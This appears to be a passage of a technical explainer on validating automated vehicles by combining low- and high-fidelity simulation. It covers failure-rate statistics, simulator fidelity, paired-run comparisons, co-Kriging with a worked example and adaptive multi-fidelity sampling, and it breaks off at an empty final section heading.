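# Combining low- and high-fidelity simulation to validate automated vehicles: accuracy gains and the role of perturbed data

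## Why validating an automated vehicle is expensive, and what simulator fidelity means

An automated driving system is software that reads a vehicle's sensors, estimates where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, plans a path, and sends steering, braking and throttle commands. Validating it means gathering evidence that it drives safely enough in the conditions its developers intend it for. Developers do some of this on public roads and closed tracks but most of it in simulation, where computer models replace the road, the traffic, the sensors and often the vehicle itself. The most realistic simulators are slow, so researchers try to combine results from a few tests in a realistic simulator or on the road with results from many tests in a faster, simplified simulator.

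### How many miles a rare event needs

It is hard to show that a car is safe by driving it and counting what goes wrong, because the events people care about most hardly ever happen. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death for that record to count as evidence of a rate that low.

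Suppose the fleet has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The probability of driving n miles with no failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, a tester needs a record so long that a fleet with rate F would produce it by luck with probability of at most 1 − C. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

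n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the required distance is roughly three divided by the death rate per mile. For the 2025 rate, that is about 272 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

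This requirement assumes no deaths during testing, and one death raises it to about 430 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than just showing that it is below some limit, requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven roughly the smaller of these distances. It counted more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and over 270 million three months later (Waymo, 2026). But the calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo publishes figures for crashes with serious injuries or worse. It reports 47 fewer of these than human drivers would have had, a 94 percent reduction, which leaves about three. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than another forty years to reach the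 8.8 billion miles. It drove its miles after putting the cars into service, so they cannot help a developer decide whether to release a first vehicle. They also do not settle whether the next software version is safe, because a change to the software can call for new evidence, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. A team cannot wait for another 272 million miles to learn whether a change made the car worse.

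Road data can measure the rate of everyday crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough by Kalra and Paddock's formula to estimate the rate to within about 25 percent. Developers turn to simulation for rare and severe crashes and for new software versions.

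### How a scenario test runs

In scenario testing, the tester sets up difficult traffic situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Each situation is called a scenario. In *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as a car approaching a slower one on a straight road. A logical scenario gives ranges for the numbers involved. A concrete scenario fixes every number, and only a concrete scenario can be run.

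*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) tested an automated vehicle approaching a slower car. It varied the speed of the vehicle under test from 5 to 25 metres per second in steps of 2, the speed of the car ahead from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of 2, and the starting gap from 50 to 100 metres in steps of 5. Each parameter takes eleven values, so the full grid holds 1,331 concrete scenarios. A fourth parameter with eleven values, such as when the car ahead brakes, would raise that to 14,641.

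For each one, the simulator puts the vehicle in its starting position and then repeats a cycle. It computes what the driving system would sense, the driving system returns steering, throttle and brake commands, and the simulator moves everything forward by a small time step. Engineers call this a closed loop because what the system does now changes what it senses next. Playing back a recorded drive lacks this property, and Zhong and colleagues note that the replay quickly becomes unrealistic once the vehicle leaves the recorded path.

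After the run, a program computes a safety measure from the log. Two especially common measures are minimum distance, which is the closest the vehicle came to anything else, and time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. For example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind one travelling at 15, has a time to collision of five seconds. A threshold then turns the measure into a pass or a fail. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) fails a run in which another car cuts in and the time to collision drops below half a second. For a motorway lane change, it fails any run in which the vehicle comes within half a metre of another or ends more than two metres from its goal.

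Other researchers use a graded score. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, multiply the share of the route completed by the share of time spent in the correct lane, then by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.65 for each collision with a pavement. A flawless drive scores 1, and the same drive with one vehicle collision scores 0.60. The choice between a graded score and a pass/fail verdict matters when two simulators run the same scenario. If one produces a time to collision of 0.49 seconds and the other 0.51, a pass/fail threshold between those values gives opposite verdicts even though the measurements are practically identical.

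### The parts of fidelity

Simulation lets testers repeat dangerous situations cheaply, safely and in parallel, but every result depends on the models behind it. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that a simulator more benign than reality gives false confidence, while one with faults of its own raises false alarms. The same two errors arise between a low-fidelity simulator and a high-fidelity one. A missed failure occurs only in the high-fidelity simulator, and a spurious failure occurs only in the low-fidelity one.

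How often either happens depends on fidelity, meaning how closely a simulator reproduces sensing, vehicle motion and other road users. People often speak of it as a single dial. It has several parts, and a simulator can be realistic in one and crude in another. (Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies, divide a test even more finely, into six components that can each be real or simulated. Their list adds the vehicle's estimate of its own position and the computer that runs the driving software.)

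**Sensors.** A high-fidelity simulator generates camera images or the point clouds of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and the driving system has to find pedestrians in them. A low-fidelity simulator typically supplies the true position of every object instead, so the system never detects a pedestrian late or mistakes a shadow for one. Such a simulator can test planning and control, but as Zhong and colleagues observe, a two-dimensional simulator cannot test a complete system that takes in raw sensor data.

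**Vehicle dynamics.** CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, computes the forces on a rigid vehicle body, and the commercial simulator BeamNG.tech also models how the body deforms. Simple simulators tend to use a kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one and derives the path from geometry alone. In this model, a car with wheelbase L, speed v and steering angle δ changes its heading at the rate v·tan(δ)/L. This rate doesn't depend on mass or tyre grip, so the model car corners the same way on ice as on dry asphalt.

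In the simplest simulations, other cars and pedestrians follow a script and never react to the vehicle under test. A more expensive simulator does not necessarily improve on this. In the emergency-braking test of Sorokin and colleagues, a pedestrian sets off when the car reaches a given distance and crosses at a given speed. The two simulators differed in sensors and physics, but the researchers deliberately kept the pedestrian's behaviour equally simple in both and checked that the paths matched, so that any difference in outcome would come from the simulators and not from mismatched scenarios.

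The **time step** is the interval between updates of the simulated world. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 2.5 metres between updates at ten updates a second, and about 40 centimetres at sixty. Osikowicz and colleagues varied only this setting in a fast simulator named MetaDrive, and found that the computation required rose in proportion to the number of updates. In 92.5 percent of 1,000 random scenarios, the driving score changed by less than 0.05 from one frame rate (the number of updates per second) to the next. They found no visible trait, such as road type, that distinguished the remaining, more sensitive scenarios.

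These parts can differ in fidelity within one simulator, so "high fidelity" means little unless we know which part it refers to. For example, Sorokin and colleagues used CARLA as their high-fidelity simulator in two of three tests, but ran it with a time step of 0.15 seconds, which is coarser than the lowest-fidelity setting in the study by Osikowicz and colleagues.

### What a run costs

The table shows recent run times, given as average seconds per test for Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, and FrenetiX, a path planner from the Technical University of Munich, and as relative computing time for the lowest and highest frame rates in MetaDrive. The last column is the calculated share of computing time a tester would save by moving every run to the faster setting.

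| Test | Cheap setting | Expensive setting | Ratio | Upper limit on saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, emergency braking (Sorokin and colleagues) | 16 s | 30 s | 1.8 | 46% |
| Autoware Mini, cut-in (Sorokin and colleagues) | 15 s | 28 s | 1.9 | 48% |
| FrenetiX, lane change (Sorokin and colleagues) | 80 s | 320 s | 4.0 | 75% |
| MetaDrive, 10 or 60 updates a second (Osikowicz and colleagues) | 1 unit | 6 units | 6.0 | 83% |

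These ratios are smaller than the contrast between a flat map and a photorealistic city might suggest, probably in part because the driving software has to run at its own speed in both cases. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) addresses this problem for the full software of a racing car, where one test can last several minutes. It speeds up the simulator, the software's clock and the frequency of every process by the same factor. Results matched those of real-time runs as long as the hardware kept up. Beyond that point, the simulator and the driving software both lagged, and the runs became inconsistent.

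Even short runs add up to a long total time. The experiments of Sorokin and colleagues took more than 27,000 runs and about 480 hours on one well-equipped machine. Osikowicz and colleagues estimate that repeating their evaluation in a heavier simulator would take 160 days, for 230,000 runs at a minute each. The grid of 1,331 scenarios described above would take about six hours at 16 seconds per run and about five days at 320 seconds. Adding the fourth parameter would increase the five days to 54.

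### What testers want to know

Whether a low-fidelity simulation result can replace a high-fidelity one depends on how the result will be used, and studies in this field have three different aims.

One aim of testing is to estimate an average, such as the mean distance to the nearest vehicle, or a failure rate, which is the average of results scored 1 for fail and 0 for pass. *Sim2Val* (2025) estimates real-world averages of this kind using paired runs, in which the same scenario runs on two platforms, here a real drive and its simulated reconstruction. A second aim is to predict the outcome of a particular scenario without running it on the expensive platform. This is the usual purpose of a surrogate model, a statistical model that maps a scenario's parameters to its likely result. The third aim is to find failures, as many or as severe as possible, so that engineers can fix them.

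Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose that ten of 100 scenarios fail in the low-fidelity simulator and ten fail in the high-fidelity one, with no scenario failing in both. The low-fidelity simulator gets the failure rate exactly right, at 10 percent, but predicts none of the high-fidelity failures. A search for failures can tolerate spurious ones because a second run in the high-fidelity simulator exposes them, though this takes extra computing time. Missed failures are worse because nobody reruns a scenario that passed. A search that finds 200 failures also reveals little about how often the car would fail in traffic, because it focuses on the most dangerous part of the parameter range. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, treat estimation and discovery as separate needs for similar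 reasons, and designed their method to serve both.

Training differs from validation, although it uses the same simulators and often the same vocabulary. *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2025), for example, tunes the settings of a vehicle controller. It first identifies promising settings in simulation, then measures them on the real vehicle and corrects the model as results come in. If the simulator is somewhat wrong, the tuning takes a few more real runs, but the resulting controller may be just as good. Validation produces a claim about a fixed system, so an uncorrected error in the simulator becomes an error in that claim.

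Developers often train perception models on deliberately degraded images so that the models handle bad images better. If this works, the model becomes more robust, meaning that its output stays stable when the input varies. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that robustness does not establish correspondence with reality. A study in which noisy training data produced a better pedestrian detector is therefore not evidence that adding noise to a low-fidelity simulator brings its test results closer to those of a high-fidelity one.

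## How well results from simple simulators match realistic ones

The direct way to test whether a simple simulator can replace a realistic one is to run the same driving software in both and compare the results. Several research groups have done this without trying to combine the two sets of results. They found that two simulators can produce similar averages but different results about which situations are dangerous, usually because the simple simulator leaves out some part of the driving task.

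### Idealised sensing

Tallinn University of Technology operates a small driverless shuttle on its campus. In *Scenario-based Validation for Autonomous Vehicles with Different Fidelity Levels*, Malayjerdi, Kaljavesi and colleagues (2023) tested the shuttle's driving software in about 15,000 simulated runs to see how much the choice of simulator mattered. They used the simulator of Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, for low fidelity and CARLA for high fidelity. The shuttle had to overtake a vehicle moving at a constant speed. They varied that speed from 0 to 5 metres per second and the starting distance from 10 to 25 metres. They divided each range into five, which gave 25 scenarios, and repeated each scenario many times because outcomes varied between runs.

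Malayjerdi's doctoral thesis, *Scenario-based Validation of Safety and Performance of an Autonomous Vehicle* (2023), contains the detailed results. Each row below covers 750 runs, and a run can count in more than one column.

| Planner settings | Simulator | Safe overtakes | Collisions | Came within 40 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Autoware.ai | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Default | CARLA | 27% | 12% | 34% |
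| Tuned in Autoware.ai | Autoware.ai | 52% | 24% | 29% |
| Tuned in Autoware.ai | CARLA | 27% | 17% | 27% |
| Tuned in CARLA | CARLA | 28% | 4% | 12% |

With default settings, the two simulators gave almost the same rate of safe overtakes, but the low-fidelity simulator produced nearly twice as many collisions. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the collision rate stayed between 20 and 25 percent when the researchers repeated the low-fidelity test with samples of 250 to 1,250 runs.

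The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates found so far, to tune ten settings of the shuttle's planner in the low-fidelity simulator. This raised the rate of safe overtakes in that simulator from 29 to 52 percent. In CARLA, the same settings left that rate at 27 percent and raised collisions from 12 to 17 percent. In two of the 25 scenarios, both with the other vehicle moving at only 1.25 metres per second, the shuttle crashed in nearly every run.

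Plots of the crashes suggest why. The low-fidelity simulator always gave the planner the other vehicle as a complete box. In CARLA the shuttle had to detect it by lidar, which registers only the surfaces its laser reaches, so the vehicle's apparent size kept changing and sometimes the vehicle vanished altogether. The software that predicts other vehicles' movements then lost track of it, and the shuttle cut back in too early. In effect, the algorithm had found good settings for a shuttle with perfect sight. (The CARLA runs also included the shuttle's own localisation software and different physics, so this was not a controlled test of sensing alone.)

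Tuning directly in CARLA worked better than tuning in the low-fidelity simulator and took less time. It needed 455 runs and 14 hours, compared with 8,750 runs and 50 hours, even though each CARLA run took about 4.5 times as long. Collisions fell to 4 percent, but the rate of safe overtakes barely changed.

In another experiment, Malayjerdi used an even simpler simulation. SUMO, a two-dimensional traffic simulator, moved the shuttle past a parked vehicle by fixed rules, without the driving software. Malayjerdi then repeated 87 scenarios, 59 of which had failed in SUMO, in a high-fidelity simulator with the real software. None ended in a collision this time, including those that had ended in a crash in SUMO. In 50 of them the shuttle stayed where it was because its planner could not find a way around an object less than about 12 metres ahead, a fault that the SUMO runs had not revealed.

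### Simplified dynamics

Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues (2025) excluded sensing from their comparison in *MultiDrive*. They linked CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator, to BeamNG.tech and ran the FrenetiX planner in both. CommonRoad moves the car exactly along the planned path. In BeamNG.tech, a controller turns the plan into steering and throttle commands, and the simulated physics determines where the car ends up. The planner then plans again from that position. Since the planner receives exact positions in both simulators, any difference in the result comes from how the car moves.

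The researchers built 78 scenarios with one vehicle and two with several. In all 80, the vehicles' starting positions and headings matched perfectly across the two simulators. The researchers measured agreement by lateral displacement, the sideways distance between the two paths. When they varied the radius and angle of a bend, displacement grew as the turns became sharper. They also tested three BeamNG.tech vehicles on a route with a left and a right bend: a touring car, an off-road vehicle and a small city car. Road shape affected displacement more than vehicle choice did, though the city car had the largest displacement. All three followed the planned speed closely.

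Bends cause trouble because a simulator that places the car on its planned path will take it around a bend even at speeds where real tyres would lose their grip. A car travelling at speed v around a bend of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which its tyres have to supply. At 5 metres per second on a 10-metre radius, that is 2.5 metres per second squared, well within the grip of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt. At 10 metres per second, it is 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most road tyres can manage.

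Kaufeld and colleagues measured how far the paths diverged, but not how often the divergence changed a pass into a fail, which testers need to know. A difference of twenty centimetres that is harmless on an empty road could change the result next to a parked lorry. Their tool could also run only scenarios in which every vehicle starts from a standstill, so it could not run one that begins with a car cutting in at motorway speed.

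A run took 14 seconds on average in CommonRoad and 182 in BeamNG.tech, 13 times as long. Sorokin and colleagues measured a ratio of only 4 for the same planner and simulators, but on a different machine and with different scenarios. The time saved by using the simpler simulator may therefore differ between set-ups.

### Timing and the reactions of others

Kaufeld and colleagues also removed timing as a source of error by making the simulation wait at every step until the planner had finished. A real car keeps moving while its computer plans the next move. Even in simulation, a braking command can take effect up to one time step late. The delay makes no difference in most traffic situations, but in critical ones it can turn a near miss into a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point in their October 2026 survey of the gap between simulation and reality. Of the 179 studies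 they found that try to narrow the gap, only two model the driving computer's timing.

Differences can also grow during a run, because each simulated moment is the starting point for the next. Feedback sometimes keeps them small, as when a steering controller brings a car that has drifted wide back towards its path. Differences in drivers' decisions are not corrected in this way. If a car reaches a junction 0.3 seconds later in one simulator than in the other, the oncoming driver might wait in one run but have already started to turn in the other. The two runs then contain different traffic situations, and comparing them second by second is of little use for assessing either simulator.

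This cause has probably been measured the least. The shuttle overtook a vehicle that never changed speed, and the displacement figures from *MultiDrive* come from a car driving alone. Lambertenghi and colleagues advise researchers to separate this kind of divergence from ordinary variation between runs, badly aligned clocks, and different implementations of the pass/fail rule, all of which can look like it.

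Another way to separate causes is to replace simulated parts with physical ones in stages. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small vehicle carrying a camera and a lidar. The experiments compared two driving systems across pure software simulation, a physical vehicle in a simulated world, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real tests, assessing actuation, perception and driving behaviour separately.

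### Comparisons with real vehicles

High-fidelity simulators can also differ from real roads. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) report an early test of this with a full-size car. They reproduced part of a Californian test track in the LGSVL simulator, using laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause lasted. They then chose some safe and some unsafe simulated cases to repeat on the track with a dummy pedestrian.

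The track tests matched the simulation in 93.3 percent of the cases that were safe in simulation but only 62.5 percent of the unsafe ones, even though the simulation used a photorealistic copy of the site. The car hit the dummy in one of the track tests that were unsafe as predicted. The researchers picked the cases by hand from one scenario, so these percentages don't show how often the simulator is wrong in general.

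In *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, Buitenweg (2025) asked whether a second, simpler simulator could reveal the gap between simulation and reality before tests on a real vehicle. Buitenweg trained 20 neural networks in CARLA to steer by camera, then tested them in CARLA, in Gym-Duckietown, a basic simulator, and on the Duckiebot, a small robot car. Each network drove for 100,000 time steps in each simulator and attempted ten laps on the real track. Performance was measured as the percentage of laps completed.

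| Camera input | Networks | Mean difference, CARLA and real track | Mean difference, Gym-Duckietown and real track | Correlation, Gym-Duckietown and real track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8 | 66.25 points | 10.6 points | 0.80 |
| Greyscale | 8 | 75.8 points | 14.9 points | 0.41 |
| Labelled by type of surface | 4 | 47.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.89 |

All eight colour networks completed every lap in CARLA, but their scores on the real track ranged from 0 to 80 percent, so the CARLA results did not distinguish good networks from useless ones. Results from the simpler simulator distinguished them much better. Its road layout closely matches the Duckiebot's track, while the CARLA test used the streets of a virtual town. Resemblance to the target may well matter more than detail, but the networks had also trained in CARLA, which would raise their scores there however detailed the simulator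 was.

The correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. In the bottom row, three of the four networks completed five of ten real laps and the other completed six, so the figure of 0.89 depends on a single lap. Removing the best colour network lowers the correlation for colour networks from 0.80 to about 0.53. Ten laps is also a small sample, so a network that truly completes half its laps would complete fewer than three or more than seven about one time in ten. Buitenweg concludes that real tests remain necessary, and names wheel slip and differences in turning radius, which the study did not model, as notable contributors to the gap.

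The wider literature also has little evidence about outcomes. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 compare simulation and reality directly or in matched conditions. But 107 report how well sensor data or perception results correspond, while only 34 report a safety outcome such as collisions, and eight give a pass/fail or disengagement rate (how often a human has to take over). Sixty-one studies use at least two of four kinds of measure (perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and three use all four. Even these do not necessarily show whether an error in the sensor data changes the verdict, and a more realistic image may have no effect on how the car drives.

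### Agreement on safe and dangerous scenarios

The survey calls for collections of paired runs that report every combination of pass and fail. A single agreement rate can hide the errors that matter most, as the invented counts in the following table show.

| Invented example, 1,000 scenarios | High fidelity: pass | High fidelity: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Low fidelity: pass** | 930 | 40 |
| **Low fidelity: fail** | 20 | 10 |

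The simulators agree on 940 scenarios, or 94 percent, but in nearly all of these nothing went wrong. Of the 50 failures in the high-fidelity simulator, the low-fidelity one shows only ten, so it misses 80 percent of them. A program that always predicted "pass" would agree with the high-fidelity simulator on 950 scenarios.

The agreement rate also depends on which scenarios the tester picks. In this example, the low-fidelity simulator gives the right answer for 98 percent of the safe scenarios and 20 percent of the dangerous ones. If half the chosen scenarios were dangerous and these two rates stayed the same, overall agreement would drop to 59 percent. An agreement rate from ordinary traffic is therefore a poor predictor of agreement in a search for failures, which targets dangerous scenarios.

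Simple and realistic simulators are likely to agree less in dangerous scenarios. A small difference between simulators changes the verdict only when the result is close to the pass/fail threshold, as it often is in these scenarios. The difference is also likely to be larger, since dangerous scenarios more often involve hard braking, sharp steering or late detection of an object, which simple simulators tend to idealise. Results from paired runs show a similar pattern. Sorokin and colleagues found that their simulators agreed on 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for another, but that both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of all scenarios.

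## Predicting high-fidelity results with a model fitted to both simulators

If a low-fidelity simulator's errors follow a regular pattern, a tester can measure them in a few scenarios and correct the results in the rest. For example, if the simulator always overstates the distance between the car and a pedestrian by one metre, the tester can subtract a metre from each result. In practice the error changes with speed, distance and timing, so researchers fit a statistical model to it. One well-established method uses two Gaussian processes, one for the low-fidelity results and one for the difference between the two simulators' results.

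### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process draws a smooth curve through a few known results and attaches an error bar to every point on it. It rests on the idea that similar scenarios give similar results, and a formula called the kernel sets how similar. For two scenarios with parameter values x and x′, a common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where s is the typical size of the variation in the results and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which results stay alike. Results one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and results three apart have almost none. If the scenario has several parameters, each can have its own length scale, and a very long one means that the parameter hardly matters. Fitting software usually picks the values of s and ℓ that make the observed results most probable.

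To predict a new scenario, the model starts from the average of the known results and adds a weighted sum of their deviations from that average. The weights come from the kernel and the positions of the runs, and nearby runs generally count most. The model also gives a standard deviation, which is close to zero at scenarios the tester has already run and grows with distance from them. (If repeated runs of one scenario give different results, the tester can add a noise term, and the curve then passes near the points instead of through them.)

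Gaussian process regression came from geostatistics, where it is called kriging, as Rex, Qian and Peterson note in *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026). Vehicle testers also use it with a single simulator. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* fits a Gaussian process to time to collision and uses it to choose the next scenario in a search for failures.

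### The two-level formula

In 2000 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan extended the method to a slow computer model with a faster approximation. For two simulators, their formula is

high-fidelity result = a × low-fidelity result + difference

The scale factor a is the same for all scenarios. The difference is a separate Gaussian process, so it can vary between scenarios. Engineers call this co-Kriging, and it extends to three or more simulators by applying the formula again at each higher level of fidelity. It is still used outside driving, for instance in *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026).

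The scale factor a is a slope, although papers usually write it as ρ, the standard symbol for a correlation. Recording the low-fidelity distances in feet instead of metres would change the scale factor but not the correlation.

*Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (Le Gratiet and Garnier, 2012) builds the model one level at a time, which makes the fitting easy to follow. An invented emergency-braking test can illustrate this. Its one parameter is the moment a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and its result is the car's minimum distance to the pedestrian. A distance under one metre is a fail. The tester first runs the low-fidelity simulator at every whole second from 0 to 8 and fits a Gaussian process to the nine results. Pedestrians who leave early have crossed before the car arrives, and those who leave late are still on the kerb when it passes, so the distance is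 smallest in between. The tester then runs the high-fidelity simulator at four of those nine times.

| Pedestrian steps off at | Low-fidelity result | 0.8 × low-fidelity result | High-fidelity result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.0 m | 6.4 m | 7.0 m | +0.6 m |
| 2 s | 4.5 m | 3.6 m | 3.9 m | +0.3 m |
| 4 s | 0.5 m | 0.4 m | not run | to be predicted |
| 6 s | 4.5 m | 3.6 m | 3.3 m | −0.3 m |
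| 8 s | 8.0 m | 6.4 m | 5.8 m | −0.6 m |

From the outer two runs to the inner two, the average low-fidelity result falls by 3.5 metres and the average high-fidelity result by 2.8 metres, so a straight-line fit gives a = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. This fit is a simple stand-in for fitting software, which would choose a and the kernel settings together, by the same rule of making the observed results most probable. Subtracting 0.8 times the low-fidelity result from the high-fidelity result leaves the differences in the last column, which fall steadily from +0.6 to −0.6.

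The tester now fits a second Gaussian process to these four differences. With a length scale of two seconds, the weights for a prediction at 4 seconds are −0.293, 0.694, 0.694 and −0.293. The outer runs get negative weights because the curve continues the trend from the outer runs to the inner ones. The four terms cancel, so the predicted difference is zero and the two-level prediction is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.4 metres, a fail.

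Without the low-fidelity simulator, the tester would have to apply the same weights to the four high-fidelity results themselves. Their average is 5.0, and the prediction is

5.0 − 0.293 × 2.0 − 0.694 × 1.1 − 0.694 × 1.7 − 0.293 × 0.8 ≈ 2.2 metres

which is a comfortable pass. The four runs straddle the dangerous moment, and nothing in them shows how deep the dip between them goes. The error bars differ too. With the spread s estimated from the four runs, the standard deviation at 4 seconds is about 1.0 metre for the one-level model and 0.2 metres for the two-level model, which has to guess only a small correction. (In general the variance of the two-level prediction is a² times the variance of the low-fidelity prediction plus the variance of the difference. The first part vanishes here because the tester ran the low-fidelity simulator at exactly 4 seconds.)

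If the tester fixes the scale factor a at 1, the differences form a less regular series (−1.0, −0.6, −1.2 and −2.2 metres), and the model predicts −0.06 metres, which would mean a collision.

The tester can check whether the prediction is right only by running the high-fidelity simulator at moments not used in the fit and comparing the results with the predictions. These held-out test data are especially important here because a Gaussian process without noise reproduces every result it was fitted to, so a perfect match to those results doesn't show how well it predicts others.

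### Combining road tests, track tests and simulation

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches*, proposed using co-Kriging to combine all of a developer's test results for a vehicle. They ranked road tests highest in fidelity, followed by track tests with virtual traffic, pure simulation and old results from earlier versions of the software. The difference term offers a way to reuse those old results after a software update. Their formula has no scale factor, which is equivalent to setting a to 1.

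They first tested the method on a made-up curve, exp(−(x/2)²), for x between −5 and 5, with two low-fidelity approximations. The better one was a somewhat wider bell curve, shifted down by 0.1, and the other was a parabola. They nested the points so that every high-fidelity point also had a low-fidelity result to subtract.

| Data in the model | Points from each source | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
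| True curve only | 4 | 0.0572 |
| With the better approximation | 4 and 7 | 0.0093 |
| With both approximations | 4, 7 and 21 | 0.0087 |

The first approximation removed 84 percent of the error, and the second removed 6 percent of what remained. That small extra gain came from the range between 4 and 5, where only the parabola had points. Huang and colleagues measured the error against the true curve, and the model had been fitted to almost none of it, so this is a fair test of prediction. But the test is easy, because there is only one parameter and the three curves are smooth bumps that peak in the same place.

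The second experiment used a lane change in which another car cuts in ahead of the vehicle under test. Its three parameters were the speed of the car cutting in, the closing speed and the distance between the cars. The researchers computed the minimum distance at 2,560 combinations of these parameters and kept 1,560 of them for testing. A one-level model fitted to 500 exact results had a mean squared error of 3.39 on the test combinations. Adding 1,000 "low-fidelity" results reduced the error by 30 percent, to 2.38.

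However, the low-fidelity results were made by adding a random error of up to half a metre to the true results, not by running a second simulator. For 500 of them, the model already had the exact answer, so the experiment measures the benefit of 500 further scenarios with almost correct answers. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 1.8 metres for the one-level model, so results within half a metre of the truth were bound to help. The added errors were also independent from one scenario to the next, so the difference term had no pattern to learn. The errors of a real low-fidelity simulator, by contrast, repeat from run to run and depend on the scenario.

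### Choosing which simulator to run next

Huang and colleagues also suggested choosing each new test by the information it would bring relative to the resources it would use, but did not test this. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022) developed and tested the idea in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, with the aim of estimating an accident rate. In their scenario, a car moving at a constant 20 metres per second cuts in ahead of an automated one. Two parameters describe the encounter: the distance between the cars at that moment and the rate at which that distance is changing. The researchers took the frequencies of these values from 414,770 real cut-ins recorded in Michigan.

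Both the high- and low-fidelity simulations modeled the automated vehicle with a standard car-following formula and differed only in their time step. The high-fidelity version updated the cars every 0.2 seconds. The low-fidelity versions updated them every 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 seconds, so the coarsest covered a ten-second encounter in two steps. The researchers assigned each version an amount of computation proportional to its number of updates, so a run with a one-second step counted as a fifth of a high-fidelity run.

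The method starts with eight high-fidelity runs and enough low-fidelity runs to take the same total computing time, then fits the two-level model (again with a equal to 1). For each simulator, an algorithm then finds the scenario where another run would most reduce the uncertainty in the accident rate. Most of that uncertainty comes from scenarios that are common in traffic and that the model cannot yet classify as safe or unsafe. The algorithm divides each reduction by the computing time of the run, carries out the run with the higher ratio, refits the model and repeats the search. In a typical case, the low-fidelity runs were scattered across the whole range of scenarios, while the high-fidelity runs clustered along the border between accidents and safe encounters, where a small error changes whether a scenario is classified as an accident.

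Gong and colleagues could check their estimates against the exact accident rate because their high-fidelity model was fast enough to run on all 414,770 encounters. They counted an encounter as an accident if the distance fell below three metres, and repeated each experiment 50 times from different starting points. The last column of the table shows how much simulation was needed for the middle 70 percent of the repeats to come within 10 percent of the true rate.

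| Low-fidelity time step | Error in the accident rate if used alone | Cost to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| None (high fidelity only) | – | 82 units |
| 0.5 s | −8% | 42 units |
| 1 s | −19% | 38 units |
| 2 s | −25% | 39 units |
| 5 s | +217% | more than 60 units |

This supports their claim of similar accuracy with half the computation for the first three time steps. A low-fidelity model that was wrong by a quarter on its own did as well as one that was wrong by 8 percent, because its errors were regular enough to correct and its runs took less computation. The advantage disappeared with the five-second step, where the low-fidelity model predicted a whole region of accidents that did not exist. The method began with 200 runs of that model and then needed high-fidelity runs to correct the resulting errors. The algorithm partly limited the problem by using fewer low-fidelity runs, about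 four for each high-fidelity run instead of six to eight.

The comparison with the full set of encounters is effectively a held-out test of the accident rate, because the runs used for fitting were a tiny fraction of the total. It doesn't measure how well the model predicted individual encounters. The bigger limitation is that both fidelity levels used the same equations with perfect knowledge of the other car. The shuttle in Tallinn did badly in CARLA largely because its lidar stopped detecting the other vehicle, and changing the time step can't reproduce that kind of error.

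### Work from 2025 and 2026

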